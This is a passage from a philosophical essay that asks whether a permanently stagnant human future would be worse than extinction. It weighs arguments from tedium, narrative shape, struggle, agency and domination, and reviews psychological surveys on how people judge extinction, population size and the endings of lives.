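The philosopher Toby Handfield agrees with Lenman that the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of particular people, who for Handfield are the last few generations. He argues that there may also be impartial reasons to prolong it, but that in time impartial reasons will probably favour a quicker end instead. Our distant descendants might then want to live on for the sake of what they love, while having an impartial duty to let the species die out.

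## Arguments that an unchanging future is worse than an ending

Handfield expects impartial reasons to favour a quicker end only in the distant future. Others think that, even at the start, endless sameness would be worse than an ending. They fear that an unchanging world would be tedious, that it would spoil the story of humanity, or that its people would have nothing to strive for and no way to change anything. Several of these worries began as arguments about one very long life, and some are much weaker when applied to a species.

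### Tedium

The best-known argument against living forever comes from a 1973 paper by the philosopher Bernard Williams about Karel Čapek's play *The Makropulos Case*. Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir of life and, in Williams's telling, is 342 years old. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." She refuses another dose and dies.

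Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, explain Williams's diagnosis through a distinction he drew between conditional and categorical desires. A conditional desire, such as wanting food or pain relief, makes sense only if one is going to live anyway. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a novel, gives a person a reason to go on living. Elina has no categorical desires left. Extended to a species, the argument looks like this:

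1. Continuing is worthwhile only while people have projects that give them a reason to go on.
2. Human nature allows only a limited range of such projects.
3. An unchanging world that lasts long enough will exhaust them.
4. A world that has exhausted them is worse than no world.

But Elina is bored because she remembers doing everything before, and nobody on a plateau would remember more than one ordinary lifetime. A child born in its millionth year would still learn to swim, make friends and fall in love for the first time. In the blog post *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel quotes a Neil Gaiman story in which an old man says that ornamental carp find their little pool a constant surprise because they remember only about thirty seconds. Schwitzgebel playfully offers a bad memory as the cure for immortal boredom. Many people would not count such a forgetful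 existence as living for ever, but new generations start fresh without anyone having to forget.

The argument may fail even for one person. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin separate pleasures that exhaust themselves from repeatable ones, such as good food, music, sex and prayer. They quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had drunk water for 62 years and still loved it. Temperament matters too, since some people find nearly everything interesting. Boredom also need not be decisive. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of someone who finds her life utterly tedious but runs a very effective malaria programme, and so would still have very good reasons to stay alive.

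People would keep writing new books on a plateau, because novels need no new technology. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that people who expect boredom instead picture art and science as a large but finite library, which an immortal reader would eventually finish. The supply of possible books is practically unlimited. If a writer had only two good choices for every word on a 300-word page, the page could take 2³⁰⁰ forms, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the 10¹⁴ lives on the hypothetical plateau. Most of those pages would be near-copies, and the philosopher Shelly Kagan worries that new works will stop being new in any way that can engage us. That is a serious worry for someone who has already seen billions of pictures, but it hardly applies to someone who will see a few thousand.

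According to IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Scheffler holds that Williams's argument applies just as well to any extremely long life, so it is not really about immortality. That makes tedium a greater danger in a flourishing future than on a plateau. If medicine gave people the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, they would live about four times as long as Elina, while people on a plateau would die at roughly the ages people do now.

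In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which safe superintelligence has made human labour obsolete. Nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality". Interesting things might run out in such a world, because people can make each great discovery only once. He expects interestingness, judged objectively, to peak around the arrival of superintelligence, stay extremely high for perhaps a decade, and then trail off to much lower levels.

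He does not conclude that life would be dull. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he compares a state of stagnation to "a living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing within fixed rules. Pleasures that don't depend on novelty could also continue. He suggests that someone's 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one they drank a century earlier. These discussions left the reviewer in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) confused about which kind of interestingness is worth valuing.

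If a world became worse than nothing once discovery ended, even the best futures would eventually be worse than nothing, because they would run out of things to discover. A stagnant world might take longer to reach that point, since its people would still have open questions, even if they lacked the instruments to answer them.

The forum post *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom* extends the worry about boredom to the far future. It starts from Jeremy Bentham's claim that pleasure and pain govern human life, and concludes that boredom would be "a metaphysical danger". Bentham's claim supports only the weaker conclusion that boredom is as bad as it feels. On the good plateau, where lives average +20, half the people would have to sink to −20 while the rest stayed at +20 before boredom made the world no better than extinction.

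### The shape of history

Velleman (1991) argues in *Well-Being and Time* that the order of events affects how good a life is. He compares a life that rises from a deprived childhood to a peaceful retirement with one that falls from a blissful childhood to a miserable old age. He expects most people to think the rising life is better, even if both contain the same amount of well-being.

Velleman argues that later events change what earlier ones mean, not that happiness counts for more simply because it comes late. A politician choosing between ten successful years in his thirties and ten in his fifties might not care which he got, until he learned that the later decade would complete a long rise and the earlier one would precede a decline. Ten troubled years of marriage may be wasted if they end in divorce, but if the same marriage becomes happy, they are part of how the couple got there.

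He concludes that deciding when to die is like deciding when to end a story, so a person may reasonably decline a few more good weeks. Experiments on endings suggest that many people share this preference for ending at a good point. Someone could apply the idea to humanity by arguing that the value of a history depends on its shape as well as on the lives in it. On this view, a history that improves for ten thousand years and then stays the same for a million has a worse shape than one that ends at its peak. If shape matters enough, this difference outweighs the value of all the lives in the unchanging period.

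But humanity doesn't have a life in the sense that a person does, and the objection can be drawn from Velleman's own paper. He assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, so it cannot care which sequence of good and bad moments it has. He infers that no sequence can be better for the cow than another, because nothing can be good in itself for a creature that cannot care about it. The same reasoning applies to humanity, which as a whole has no point of view at all. Individual people can care about the course of history, much as they care about the fate of a language, but that does not make history a life that goes well or badly for someone.

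Velleman also thinks that what is good for a person at a given moment matters in its own right, and that the good of the whole life does not simply override it. If history worked the same way, a bad overall shape would not cancel the claims of the people living during the stagnation. A later chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, goes further and holds that narrative should affect how we assess a life only when it affects experience.

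Even if a history can be more or less meaningful apart from how well anyone's life goes, as Knutzen says, an AI catastrophe would be a strange way to make ours more meaningful. If what comes last changes the meaning of what came before, a species that killed itself with its own invention would have a much worse ending than one that stopped changing. Velleman also allows that a person who can expect only hardship may reasonably refuse to die, because a later death might make a better ending.

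### Comfort without struggle

In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, written in the 1880s, Friedrich Nietzsche describes the "last man", who has given up everything difficult. The last men believe they have invented happiness. They keep warm, avoid serious quarrels, work a little to pass the time, and want neither riches nor power. They also live longest. Zarathustra means this as a warning, but the crowd begs him to turn them into last men.

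Francis Fukuyama took up the figure of the last man in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). He thought liberal democracy might be the final form of government, partly because it satisfies people's desire for equal recognition. But some people want others to recognise them as superior, and they need risk and struggle to earn it. With no just cause left to fight for, they might fight against peace and democracy. In the 1989 essay that led to the book, he wondered whether the prospect of centuries of boredom might restart history.

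As an argument about value, this has two main premises: what is best in people comes out only in struggle, and a lasting, comfortable order would remove struggle. Such an order would therefore lack what is best in people. The argument shows that this is worse than an ending only with a further premise, that comfortable lives without greatness are worse than no lives, and neither Nietzsche nor Fukuyama argues for that. Nietzsche wanted people to surpass the last man, and Fukuyama's restless citizens are a reason to doubt that the order would last.

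A plateau would not remove struggle. People would still fall ill, compete for jobs and partners, lose elections and bring up difficult children, and many would be poor. Struggle disappears much more completely in the solved world Bostrom describes in *Deep Utopia*. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom calls the loss of jobs to machines "shallow redundancy" and uses "deep redundancy" for a condition in which even exercise and study are unnecessary, because nanobots can train the body during sleep and AI can edit knowledge into the brain.

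Bostrom's remedy is "artificial purpose", meaning challenges that AI designs for people to tackle. Games and sports could also help. Astral Codex Ten points out that climbing Everest is an achievement even though people could take a helicopter. But the same review questions whether weightlifting would stay exciting if a computer could predict exactly how much each person would lift after a year's training. That problem comes from knowing too much, and people on a plateau would know only about as much as they do today.

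Existentialism is another source of the preference for struggle. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter critical of Bostrom, draws on philosophers from Kierkegaard to Beauvoir to argue that people make meaning out of a finite and precarious existence. On that view, technological maturity is the threat, and a plateau where people are still born, take risks and die would preserve what matters. The chapter also discusses Ray Brassier, who asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as facts that nobody can change. His question counts against glorifying hardship, but it doesn't support ending human life.

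A struggle is often better to watch than to live through. The forum post *God Mode is Boring* compares imagined worlds by their utility and their interestingness. A galactic version of *Game of Thrones* has politics, love, war and beautiful art, but also slaves and misery. Pala, the island in Aldous Huxley's novel *Island*, has healthy people, rock climbing and its own philosophy. Pala does well on both measures, although it is small and contains little suffering.

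### Agency and hope

The argument from agency assumes that a good life requires some real influence over how things go. In a permanently stagnant world, nobody has that influence or can hope to gain it, even if they have plenty to struggle with. If a life without either the influence or the hope is worse than no life, then a stagnant world is worse than an empty one.

Most people who have ever lived had almost no influence over the course of history, and many of them lived well. They raised children, dug wells and looked after their neighbours, and people on a plateau would still need to do these things. This is another advantage of a plateau over the solved world. Hammerton explains that, on Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life requires actually producing something of value, which is hard if machines do everything better. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating what is good might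 be enough, and that great pleasure and beauty might make up for any missing meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh such goods against one another.

A nurse in a stagnant world would not need Bostrom's answer, because her patients would need her. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* mentions another of his proposals, that friends could give one another a purpose by asking for things that only a particular person can do. In a stagnant world, friends would already need things from one another and would not have to create those needs on purpose.

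Looking back on his reply to Williams, Fischer agrees with the philosopher Kieran Setiya that telic activities, such as curing cancer, aim at a goal and can lose their appeal once people reach it. Atelic activities, such as listening to music or walking with a friend, have no end point, and some can stay compelling indefinitely. A plateau would rule out some of the greatest telic projects but have little effect on atelic activities.

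Hope is harder to replace. People who suffer a grave injustice often bear it because they think their grandchildren will be free, and reformers have to believe that reform is possible. If everyone knew that nothing would ever improve, they would lose that comfort. In a fair and prosperous society, the loss would mainly disappoint the ambitious, but in a cruel one it would make every other harm harder to bear. People could rarely be certain, though, that improvement was impossible. In Greaves's example of a dictatorship that is secretly impossible to overthrow, the subjects reasonably go on hoping.

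### Domination

If the order is cruel, there is a more direct argument for preferring an end:

1. An order that enslaves or torments people wrongs each of them.
2. They cannot overthrow it or leave it, and neither can their children.
3. As long as humanity continues under it, there will be new victims.
4. It is better for there to be no people than for there to be people whom such an order will certainly wrong.

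Unlike the worries about boredom or the shape of history, this complaint belongs first of all to the people inside the world.

The last premise is the doubtful one, because someone can suffer a terrible wrong and still have a life worth living. Slaveholders wronged the people they enslaved about as gravely as anyone can, yet many enslaved people fell in love, had children, kept their faith and fought to stay alive. The wrong done to them was a reason to free them, and killing them would have wronged them again.

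Domination does not always make people unhappy, either. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will. In MacAskill's scenario, the rulers have designed their subjects to approve of the dictatorship, so by Pettit's standard the subjects are thoroughly dominated. But if they are healthy and enjoy their lives, it is hard to believe that an empty world would be better.

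The argument is much stronger when the order also makes people miserable and nobody can escape. Advanced AI could make that combination worse than ever before. Past tyrants could not catch everyone who fled, and their victims' suffering ended with death. A regime with perfect surveillance and very advanced medicine might prevent both escape and death for as long as it lasted. If most lives under it were worse than not existing and there was no real chance of recovery, it would be worse than extinction on both the total view and negative utilitarianism, and many people who accept neither theory would agree.

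### People who say they would rather die

Some people say they would prefer death to the future they expect. A writer opened one online discussion among people who follow AI closely by guessing that AI had perhaps a 10–20% chance of causing human extinction in the coming decades. The writer felt more distress than that figure would suggest, because life seemed likely to go badly wrong even if humanity survived. Writing, explaining things, taking pride in a skill and being of use to a friend might all end, perhaps irreversibly.

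A commenter replied that being useful, having political influence and competing with other people were essential to enjoying life, and that a future that gradually turned every human skill into a commodity seemed worse, in many ways, than sudden death. A 2025 essay on the different things people mean by AI "doom" calls a similar fear "existential ennui". In this scenario, machines might satisfy every desire better than another person could. People would then brood on their inferiority, perhaps alone, since nobody would have a reason to put up with them.

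Others in the discussion disagreed. One enjoys chess despite expecting to lose to a grandmaster at least nine times in ten. Another asked how much of the pleasure in competition comes from winning, and what a good future would look like for the people who lose. A third suspected that the original writer had mistaken ordinary ageing for a catastrophe, because people often find as they age that others no longer value what they worked to acquire. Someone else listed factory farming, illness, ageing and drudgery among the present world's problems, and did not expect to feel very nostalgic for it. People who dread a change often adapt to it, and a few people who chose to comment on one forum cannot show how common either attitude is.

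These commenters mostly complain that people would be useless amid very rapid progress, which is almost the opposite of stagnation. On a plateau without advanced AI, people would still need one another's writing, advice and skills, so anyone who shares the complaint has a reason to want a plateau. Some commenters came close to saying so. One was encouraged by political movements to block superintelligence and thought life might stay mostly the same, because people like too much about the present world to gamble with it. Another suggested ending death and pain first and letting people work out everything else slowly.

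The essay on "doom" also describes a separate fear, that the hoped-for future without death will never arrive and people will have to face ordinary old age. This is a fear of stagnation, but the people who feel it want very much to go on living.

### Not wanting to live in a world, and wanting nobody to

Someone who says "I would not want to live then" may mean only that the life would not suit them, whereas "It would be better if nobody did" is a judgment about everyone else's life as well. The Makropulos story ends with a decision of each kind. Elina refuses the elixir, a decision only about her own life. Then a young woman destroys the formula over the protests of some older men, which takes the choice away from anyone else who might have wanted it.

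People who imagine living in a distant future tend to imagine still having their present desires. A modern city-dweller might find a forager's life unbearable, and a medieval monk might feel the same about life in a modern city, but neither reaction shows that the life is bad for people who grow up in it. Desires also change within a single life. 1000-Word Philosophy observes that toddlers have good reasons to live long into adulthood, even though they will then pursue things no toddler would consider. Bayesian Investor expects that living for millions of years would greatly change how it feels to have, or lack, a guiding purpose.

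A stagnant world would be worse than a world with no people only if the lives in it were bad for those living them, or if something else were bad enough to outweigh those lives. Tedium and powerlessness could make the lives bad, but only if they made people miserable, and descendants who had never known anything else might feel no loss.

The arguments from shape and struggle don't depend on how the inhabitants feel, so they could in principle count against a happy world. But to make the good plateau worse than extinction, a poor shape or a lack of greatness would have to outweigh everything that makes a hundred trillion lives worth living. The drab plateau, which is like Parfit's Drab Eternity, has less than a sixth as much welfare to outweigh, so these flaws could more easily make it worse than extinction.

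A future of lasting misery would be worse than an empty world even without such a flaw, because the lives in it are bad for the people who live them. Even then, people who came to think their world was not worth continuing might be able to end it without a catastrophe, by having no more children. In a stagnant but free world, each generation could make that choice for itself, and would know far more about its own life than anyone can know today. An AI that killed everyone now would take the choice away from all of them, as would a regime that forced people to reproduce or manufactured new minds to rule over.

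## What surveys and experiments show about people's judgments

Philosophers often rest their arguments on guesses about what most people think. Parfit guessed that most people would see the deaths of the first 99% of humanity as a greater loss than the deaths of the last 1%. Scheffler guessed that universal infertility would horrify people, and Velleman guessed that people prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse. Psychologists have tested several such guesses. The results don't show which outcome is worse, because a popular view can be wrong, but they help explain why people disagree.

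### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison in an experiment. They asked 257 people in Britain to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. No catastrophe was ranked best and extinction worst by 83% of participants. The researchers then asked this group whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Only 23% chose the second. This fits Parfit's prediction that most people would consider the first difference greater, a view he thought was mistaken.

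Other groups answered the same questions about altered catastrophes. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe killed nobody but left people unable to have children. The researchers reminded another group that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and told yet another that survivors would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. They then repeated the experiment in the United States. The table gives the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% made the greater difference, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

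| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the victims. To them, killing 80% of humanity is almost as horrible as killing everyone, so the remaining deaths seem to add little. When the victims are zebras, or nobody dies, people pay more attention to the end of the species. The evidence from sterilisation is weaker, because the American figure of 29% may differ from 19% only by chance. It also supports Scheffler only weakly, since most people in both countries still thought that sterilising the first 80% made the greater difference.

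The reminder of the long term is the most relevant to stagnation, because it mentions a long future without promising a good one. In a separate US survey of 183 people, Schubert and colleagues found that participants expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, with an average answer of 4.5 on a scale where 4 meant "about as good" and 7 meant "much better". If the British participants expected something similar, about half of them thought it worse to lose the last fifth of humanity and a long, fairly ordinary future than to lose the first four-fifths. That share rose to about three-quarters when participants were promised a utopia. This interpretation combines two samples, and some participants may have imagined steady improvement, so it is only a rough guide to how they would judge a plateau. Still, it suggests many people would see extinction as a special loss even if life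 never got much better.

In the US survey, people who expected a better future tended to judge extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Someone who came to believe that the world had permanently stagnated might therefore mind extinction less. But the correlation does not show that one belief causes the other, and temperament may explain part of it, because people who called themselves optimists also judged extinction to be worse.

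The percentages in the table leave out some of the most relevant participants. Researchers did not ask people about the differences between outcomes if they gave an unexpected ranking, such as placing extinction above survival in a ruined world. About 17% of the British group who read the original version gave an unexpected ranking of some kind, as did 34% of University of Oxford students in a further test. The students' figure fell to 15% when survival led to utopia, which suggests that some of them ranked the outcomes differently depending on what future the survivors could expect.

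People who devote themselves to reducing existential risk answer very differently from the public. Among 28 of them who ranked the original outcomes as expected, 86% thought the step to extinction made the greater difference, without any reminder or promise. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more members of the public might agree if they reflected, partly because people who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to take this view. They may be right, but the participants who received a reminder were told only that the future might be long. A reminder that it might be miserable or never improve could have moved people the other way.

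### Extinction among other priorities

Not everyone thinks extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two samples in the United States and one in China whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity died out in roughly the next hundred years. Between 66% and 70% of each sample said bad, 7% to 9% said good, and 21% to 27% said neither. The samples were small (143 to 251 people each), and the surveys took place between 2022 and 2024, when AI was much less capable than it is now.

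The many "neither" answers are hard to interpret. On the equivalence view, a painless and voluntary extinction would be neither good nor bad, but most participants pictured a catastrophe with great suffering. Some may have thought that humanity does as much harm as good, and others may have found the matter too remote to have an opinion.

The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for calling extinction bad were that it would destroy all human progress, break a duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to the people who died. A contented plateau would avoid nearly all of this because it would keep the progress people have already made and kill nobody, though some people might think the duty to future generations includes giving them a chance of something better.

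When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% of an American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another American sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above transport and car crashes. Participants disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about where to rank any other issue.

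People gave preventing extinction a low priority even though they thought extinction was a real possibility. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. But they thought the chance would have to be about 30% or 40% before preventing extinction should come first. These thresholds are very high to someone who multiplies probabilities by lives, since a 5% chance of killing 8 billion people means 400 million expected deaths, even ignoring all later generations.

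Researchers tried to lower the thresholds in two experiments. In one, some participants first considered a danger to a city of a million people, which made the scale of extinction easier to see. The typical threshold fell from 20% to 9.5%, but participants gave extinction almost the same priority as before. In the other, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value. This lowered their typical estimate of the risk from 12% to 5% but changed neither their thresholds nor their priorities.

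Priorities also differed between the two experiments for no obvious reason. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the ordinary issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk), participants without special instructions averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, although the questions were similar. How urgently people want governments to act is therefore unreliable evidence of how much they value humanity's survival or would value a plateau.

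### Weighing happy lives against unhappy ones

Whether a stagnant world is better than none depends partly on how much happiness it takes to outweigh misery. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, as if always falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, as if always under torture. On average, participants said about 75% of the people would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world. They gave almost the same answer about a single life that mixed happy and unhappy times.

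Torture may be more intense than love, so the researchers repeated the question with mild feelings and told participants that the happiness and unhappiness were equally strong. The average proportion of happy people that participants required fell to 62%. The most common answer was 51%, which is what one would expect from someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. Most people therefore gave suffering some extra weight, but very few answered like strict negative utilitarians, for whom no proportion of happy people would be enough.

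The good version of the hypothetical plateau easily passes these tests, because 99% of its people have lives well above zero. Today's world might pass too, if we trust the survey in which about 84% of people called themselves very or quite happy. But a plateau where a third of the lives were as bad as torture would fail the average participant's test, and so count as worse than nothing, even if everyone else were blissful.

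People seem to set a stricter standard for creating a world than for judging one. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports a pilot study by Caviola's team in which 172 people said what mix of lives would make them willing to press a button that created a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. The good plateau, with 99 trillion good lives and a trillion terrible ones, falls just short of that ratio. People may set the stricter standard because whoever presses the button is responsible for every miserable life that follows. It is not obvious whether letting humanity continue is more like pressing the button or judging a world that already exists.

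Most people don't seem to share the view, which appeals to many philosophers, that adding happy people to the world is morally neutral. When Caviola and colleagues asked about adding one person to a world, participants thought that a very happy person made it better and a very unhappy person made it worse, by about the same amount. This held whether the world was empty or already had 10 billion people. Caviola and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which participants considered a couple deciding whether to have another child. Only 15% thought that the child's likely suffering mattered to the decision but its likely happiness did not.

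Even so, participants preferred larger happy populations only up to a point. The researchers described civilisations that would last for millions of years with plenty of room and resources. If everyone was happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to 10 billion. The typical ideal size was 1.5 million. If everyone was unhappy, they preferred the smaller civilisation every time, and more strongly as the numbers grew.

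These answers count against the claim that a plateau is nearly worthless compared with a flourishing civilisation that could fill the galaxy with people. A plateau with billions of people already has far more than the typical participant wanted. The Center for Reducing Suffering also concludes that the public would care more about preventing huge miserable populations than about creating huge happy ones. The data support this for populations up to 10 billion, but nobody asked participants about the trillions that space settlement might bring. Some participants may also have worried about overcrowding despite the instructions.

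Participants cared a great deal about how good the lives were. They clearly preferred 4,000 people at a happiness of +60 to 6,000 at +40, although the total happiness was the same. In another test they preferred, on average, 1,000 people at +100 to a billion people at +50. Participants told to think hard, and not follow their first reaction, moved some way towards the larger population but still leaned towards the smaller one. So people might regard the plateau as a serious loss for a different reason from Bostrom's. They would mind that the lives were worse than they could have been, and care much less about how many there were.

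Attention to average happiness even led participants to think it better to add suffering people to a miserable world, as long as the new people suffered less than those already there. Philosophers treat this implication as a very strong objection to the view that a population's value depends on its average happiness, but participants accepted it, at least until they reflected.

One result bears directly on whether a miserable civilisation would be better than none. When Caviola and colleagues asked for the ideal size of the unhappy civilisation, the typical answer was 100 people, although zero would have prevented all the suffering. They suggest that participants may have valued humanity's continued existence for its own sake, which would fit Frick's and Scheffler's views. But there are more mundane explanations. Participants may have thought the question ruled out zero, because a civilisation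 of zero people is not a civilisation. The researchers also did not specify whether other people existed elsewhere. If they did, zero would not have meant extinction.

### What a future civilisation should strive for

The largest survey on these matters is Tegmark's (2017) *Superintelligence survey*, which reports answers from the first 14,866 people to respond to an online questionnaire accompanying his book *Life 3.0*. The questionnaire asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether life should spread into the cosmos and what a future civilisation should strive for. The most popular aim was to minimise suffering, which roughly a third of respondents ranked highest, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering.

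The respondents were asked what a civilisation should do, assuming there will be one, so the result does not show that a third of them would prefer an empty world. Similarly, a patient may want a doctor to relieve pain above all and still not want to die. The respondents had also chosen to take part, so they probably knew and cared more about AI than most people do.

The survey also asked which of twelve futures people preferred. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them. In "Self-destruction", humanity kills itself before it can build superintelligence, and in "Conquerors", AI gets rid of us. Three others stop progress in some way. In "1984", a human surveillance state permanently bans certain AI research. In "Reversion", people return to a pre-technological life like the Amish. In "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence prevents anyone from building another and holds technology back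 for ever, though helpful robots are everywhere.

Extinction and stagnation therefore appeared on the same list, but the survey asked people only for their favourite of the twelve futures. A person who chose a utopia did not indicate whether they would prefer extinction or a life like that of the Amish, and hardly anyone would choose either extinction or a surveillance state as a favourite. To compare the bad futures, the survey would have had to ask people to rank all twelve or choose between them in pairs.

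### How endings change the rating of a life

Some people find a short, brilliant history more attractive than a long one that tails off, and experiments on individual lives may explain why. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies in which people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as more desirable than the same life with extra years that were only mildly pleasant. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24.

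By contrast, participants rated a terrible life higher if it continued for some additional, moderately bad years than if it ended abruptly. This is called the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps. In both cases, people preferred the life with the lower total of good minus bad.

Someone who judges a life by its average quality will show both effects. In an invented example, thirty years at +9 add up to 270, and five more years at +3 raise the total to 285 but lower the average from 9 to about 8.1. Thirty years at −9 add up to −270, and five more at −4 lower the total to −290 but raise the average to about −8.3. Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because the effects were weaker when Diener and colleagues put the same moderate years in the middle of the life. People also seem to give the ending extra weight.

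A later study tested whether events after death also affect how people judge a life. Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, asked 68 American students to rate short life stories from 0 to 100. In one, a scientist discovers a drug that cures a painful disease, and the world praises him until he dies at 75. The students gave this life an average of 86. When the story added that, after his death, people found that the drug caused birth defects and did more harm than good, the rating fell to 58. In another, a political activist dies after forty years in a terrible prison. The students rated his life 25, but 46 when the story added that his country later honoured him as a hero.

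The students even changed their estimates of how happy these men had been, by about half as much, although neither man could have known what happened after his death. The strength of the students' religious beliefs made almost no difference. Rozin and Stellar suggest that the students may have thought of a life as including more than the years between birth and death, or may have struggled to ignore what they knew and the men did not.

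If later events can change how people rate earlier lives, extinction might lower the rating of everyone who worked to benefit future generations. A prisoner can be vindicated only if someone is left to do it, and people in a permanently stagnant world could do that as well as people in a utopia. The comparison with extinction is loose, though. The scientist's rating fell because his drug turned out to be harmful, but an AI catastrophe would not show that a doctor who died in 1950 had been a bad doctor.

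Rozin and Stellar also tested whether the lives people consider good are simply those that make good stories. They asked another 38 students how interesting a book or film each life would make. These ratings had almost no relationship with how good the lives seemed. The dullest story was about Jerry, who works hard, raises two children in a small town, goes fly-fishing and dies at 75. It scored about 22 for interest but 67 for how good the life was, the second-highest such rating. This gives some reason to doubt that people would despise an uneventful world.

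### Carrying the effect over to humanity

Nobody in these experiments rated the history of a species, so it is a conjecture that people would rate humanity's history higher if it ended at its peak than if it continued on a plateau. The conjecture has some indirect support, because Caviola's participants required almost the same proportion of happiness in a population as in a single life, and they also cared about averages in populations. Someone who thinks of humanity as one long life may well feel that adding a million mildly pleasant years would make it worse.

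But the same mechanism could lead people to prefer the plateau. If someone thinks human history so far has been mostly war, hunger and early death, a million drab years would be an improvement, and the Solzhenitsyn effect would lead them to want those years. If people give endings extra weight, they should also give a very low rating to a history that ends with an AI catastrophe violently killing 8 billion people in a day, whereas a plateau might end more gently.

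Explaining a feeling does not justify it. Diener and colleagues found that participants neglected how long the lives lasted. If people treat a million years on a plateau much like a century, their rating leaves out most of the people who would live there. The extra years in the experiment also belonged to a person who had already had thirty or more good ones, at least in the invented example, while the extra years on a plateau would be the only ones its people ever had.

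### Status quo bias and the reversal test

Status quo bias, a preference for the present state of affairs merely because it is the present one, can also lead people to favour a plateau. In one experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to let them swap. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had. Someone with this bias may prefer a world like today's to both extinction and a flourishing future, but would feel quite differently if they had grown up in a poorer or richer world.

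In 2006 Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test as a way to look for status quo bias. If people think it would be bad to increase something and also bad to reduce it, they need to explain why the present amount happens to be about the best one. If they can't, it is reasonable to suspect this bias.

Hardly anyone who says that medicine has gone far enough and should stay as it is forever would want to go back to the medicine of 1900. They therefore have to explain why progress was good until about the year they were asked, and anyone who wanted medicine to stop advancing in 1900 would have had to explain the same thing.

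Bostrom and Ord accept that people can have good reasons to oppose a change even if its result would be better, because the change itself may be risky or disruptive. This reply is strong in the case of AI, since building superintelligence might kill everyone and refraining from it would not. The reversal test therefore doesn't show that people who want to stop AI out of fear are biased, but it does challenge those who say a permanent plateau would be as good as a flourishing future even if the flourishing future carried no risk.

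A second version of the test accounts for the disruption that change itself can cause. Bostrom and Ord imagine that a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that doctors cancel out the effect with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before. If nobody would want to add a new poison to stay at the old level, then that level was probably not ideal, and people resisted raising it only because it was familiar. One could tell the same story about wealth or lifespan that had stopped rising.

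The reversal test can also be a problem for people who dread endless continuation. Most of them would think it bad if humanity ended next year. If they also think it would be bad for an unchanged humanity to last another million years, they need to say roughly how long it should last, and why. Someone who agrees with Knutzen could answer that humanity should last until it has finished its work. But people with only a vague feeling that history ought to stop near its present height may be favoring the present in another way.

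It is hard to say which bias is stronger. The experiments on endings are about imaginary people, and the experiment with mugs is about small gifts, so we can't learn much from either about how a person would choose between an unchanging world and no world at all.

### The wish to see society collapse

A few people seem to want destruction for its own sake. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux measure what they call the "need for chaos" by asking how far people agree with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". Their main explanation is that people who want status but feel shut out of it hope to gain from disorder.

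Agreement with these statements is a poor measure of how many people prefer extinction. People who hope to gain status after a collapse need a society to survive it, and one of the statements is about tearing institutions down and starting over. People who want to start over are complaining about a society that will not change, so they might hate a plateau, but they would get nothing from extinction. The 7% to 9% who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good are better evidence, because the question was about extinction itself. But they did not say whether they were comparing extinction with the world as it is, a worse world that they expected, or one in which humans no longer harmed other animals.

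### Polls on slowing down or giving up superintelligence

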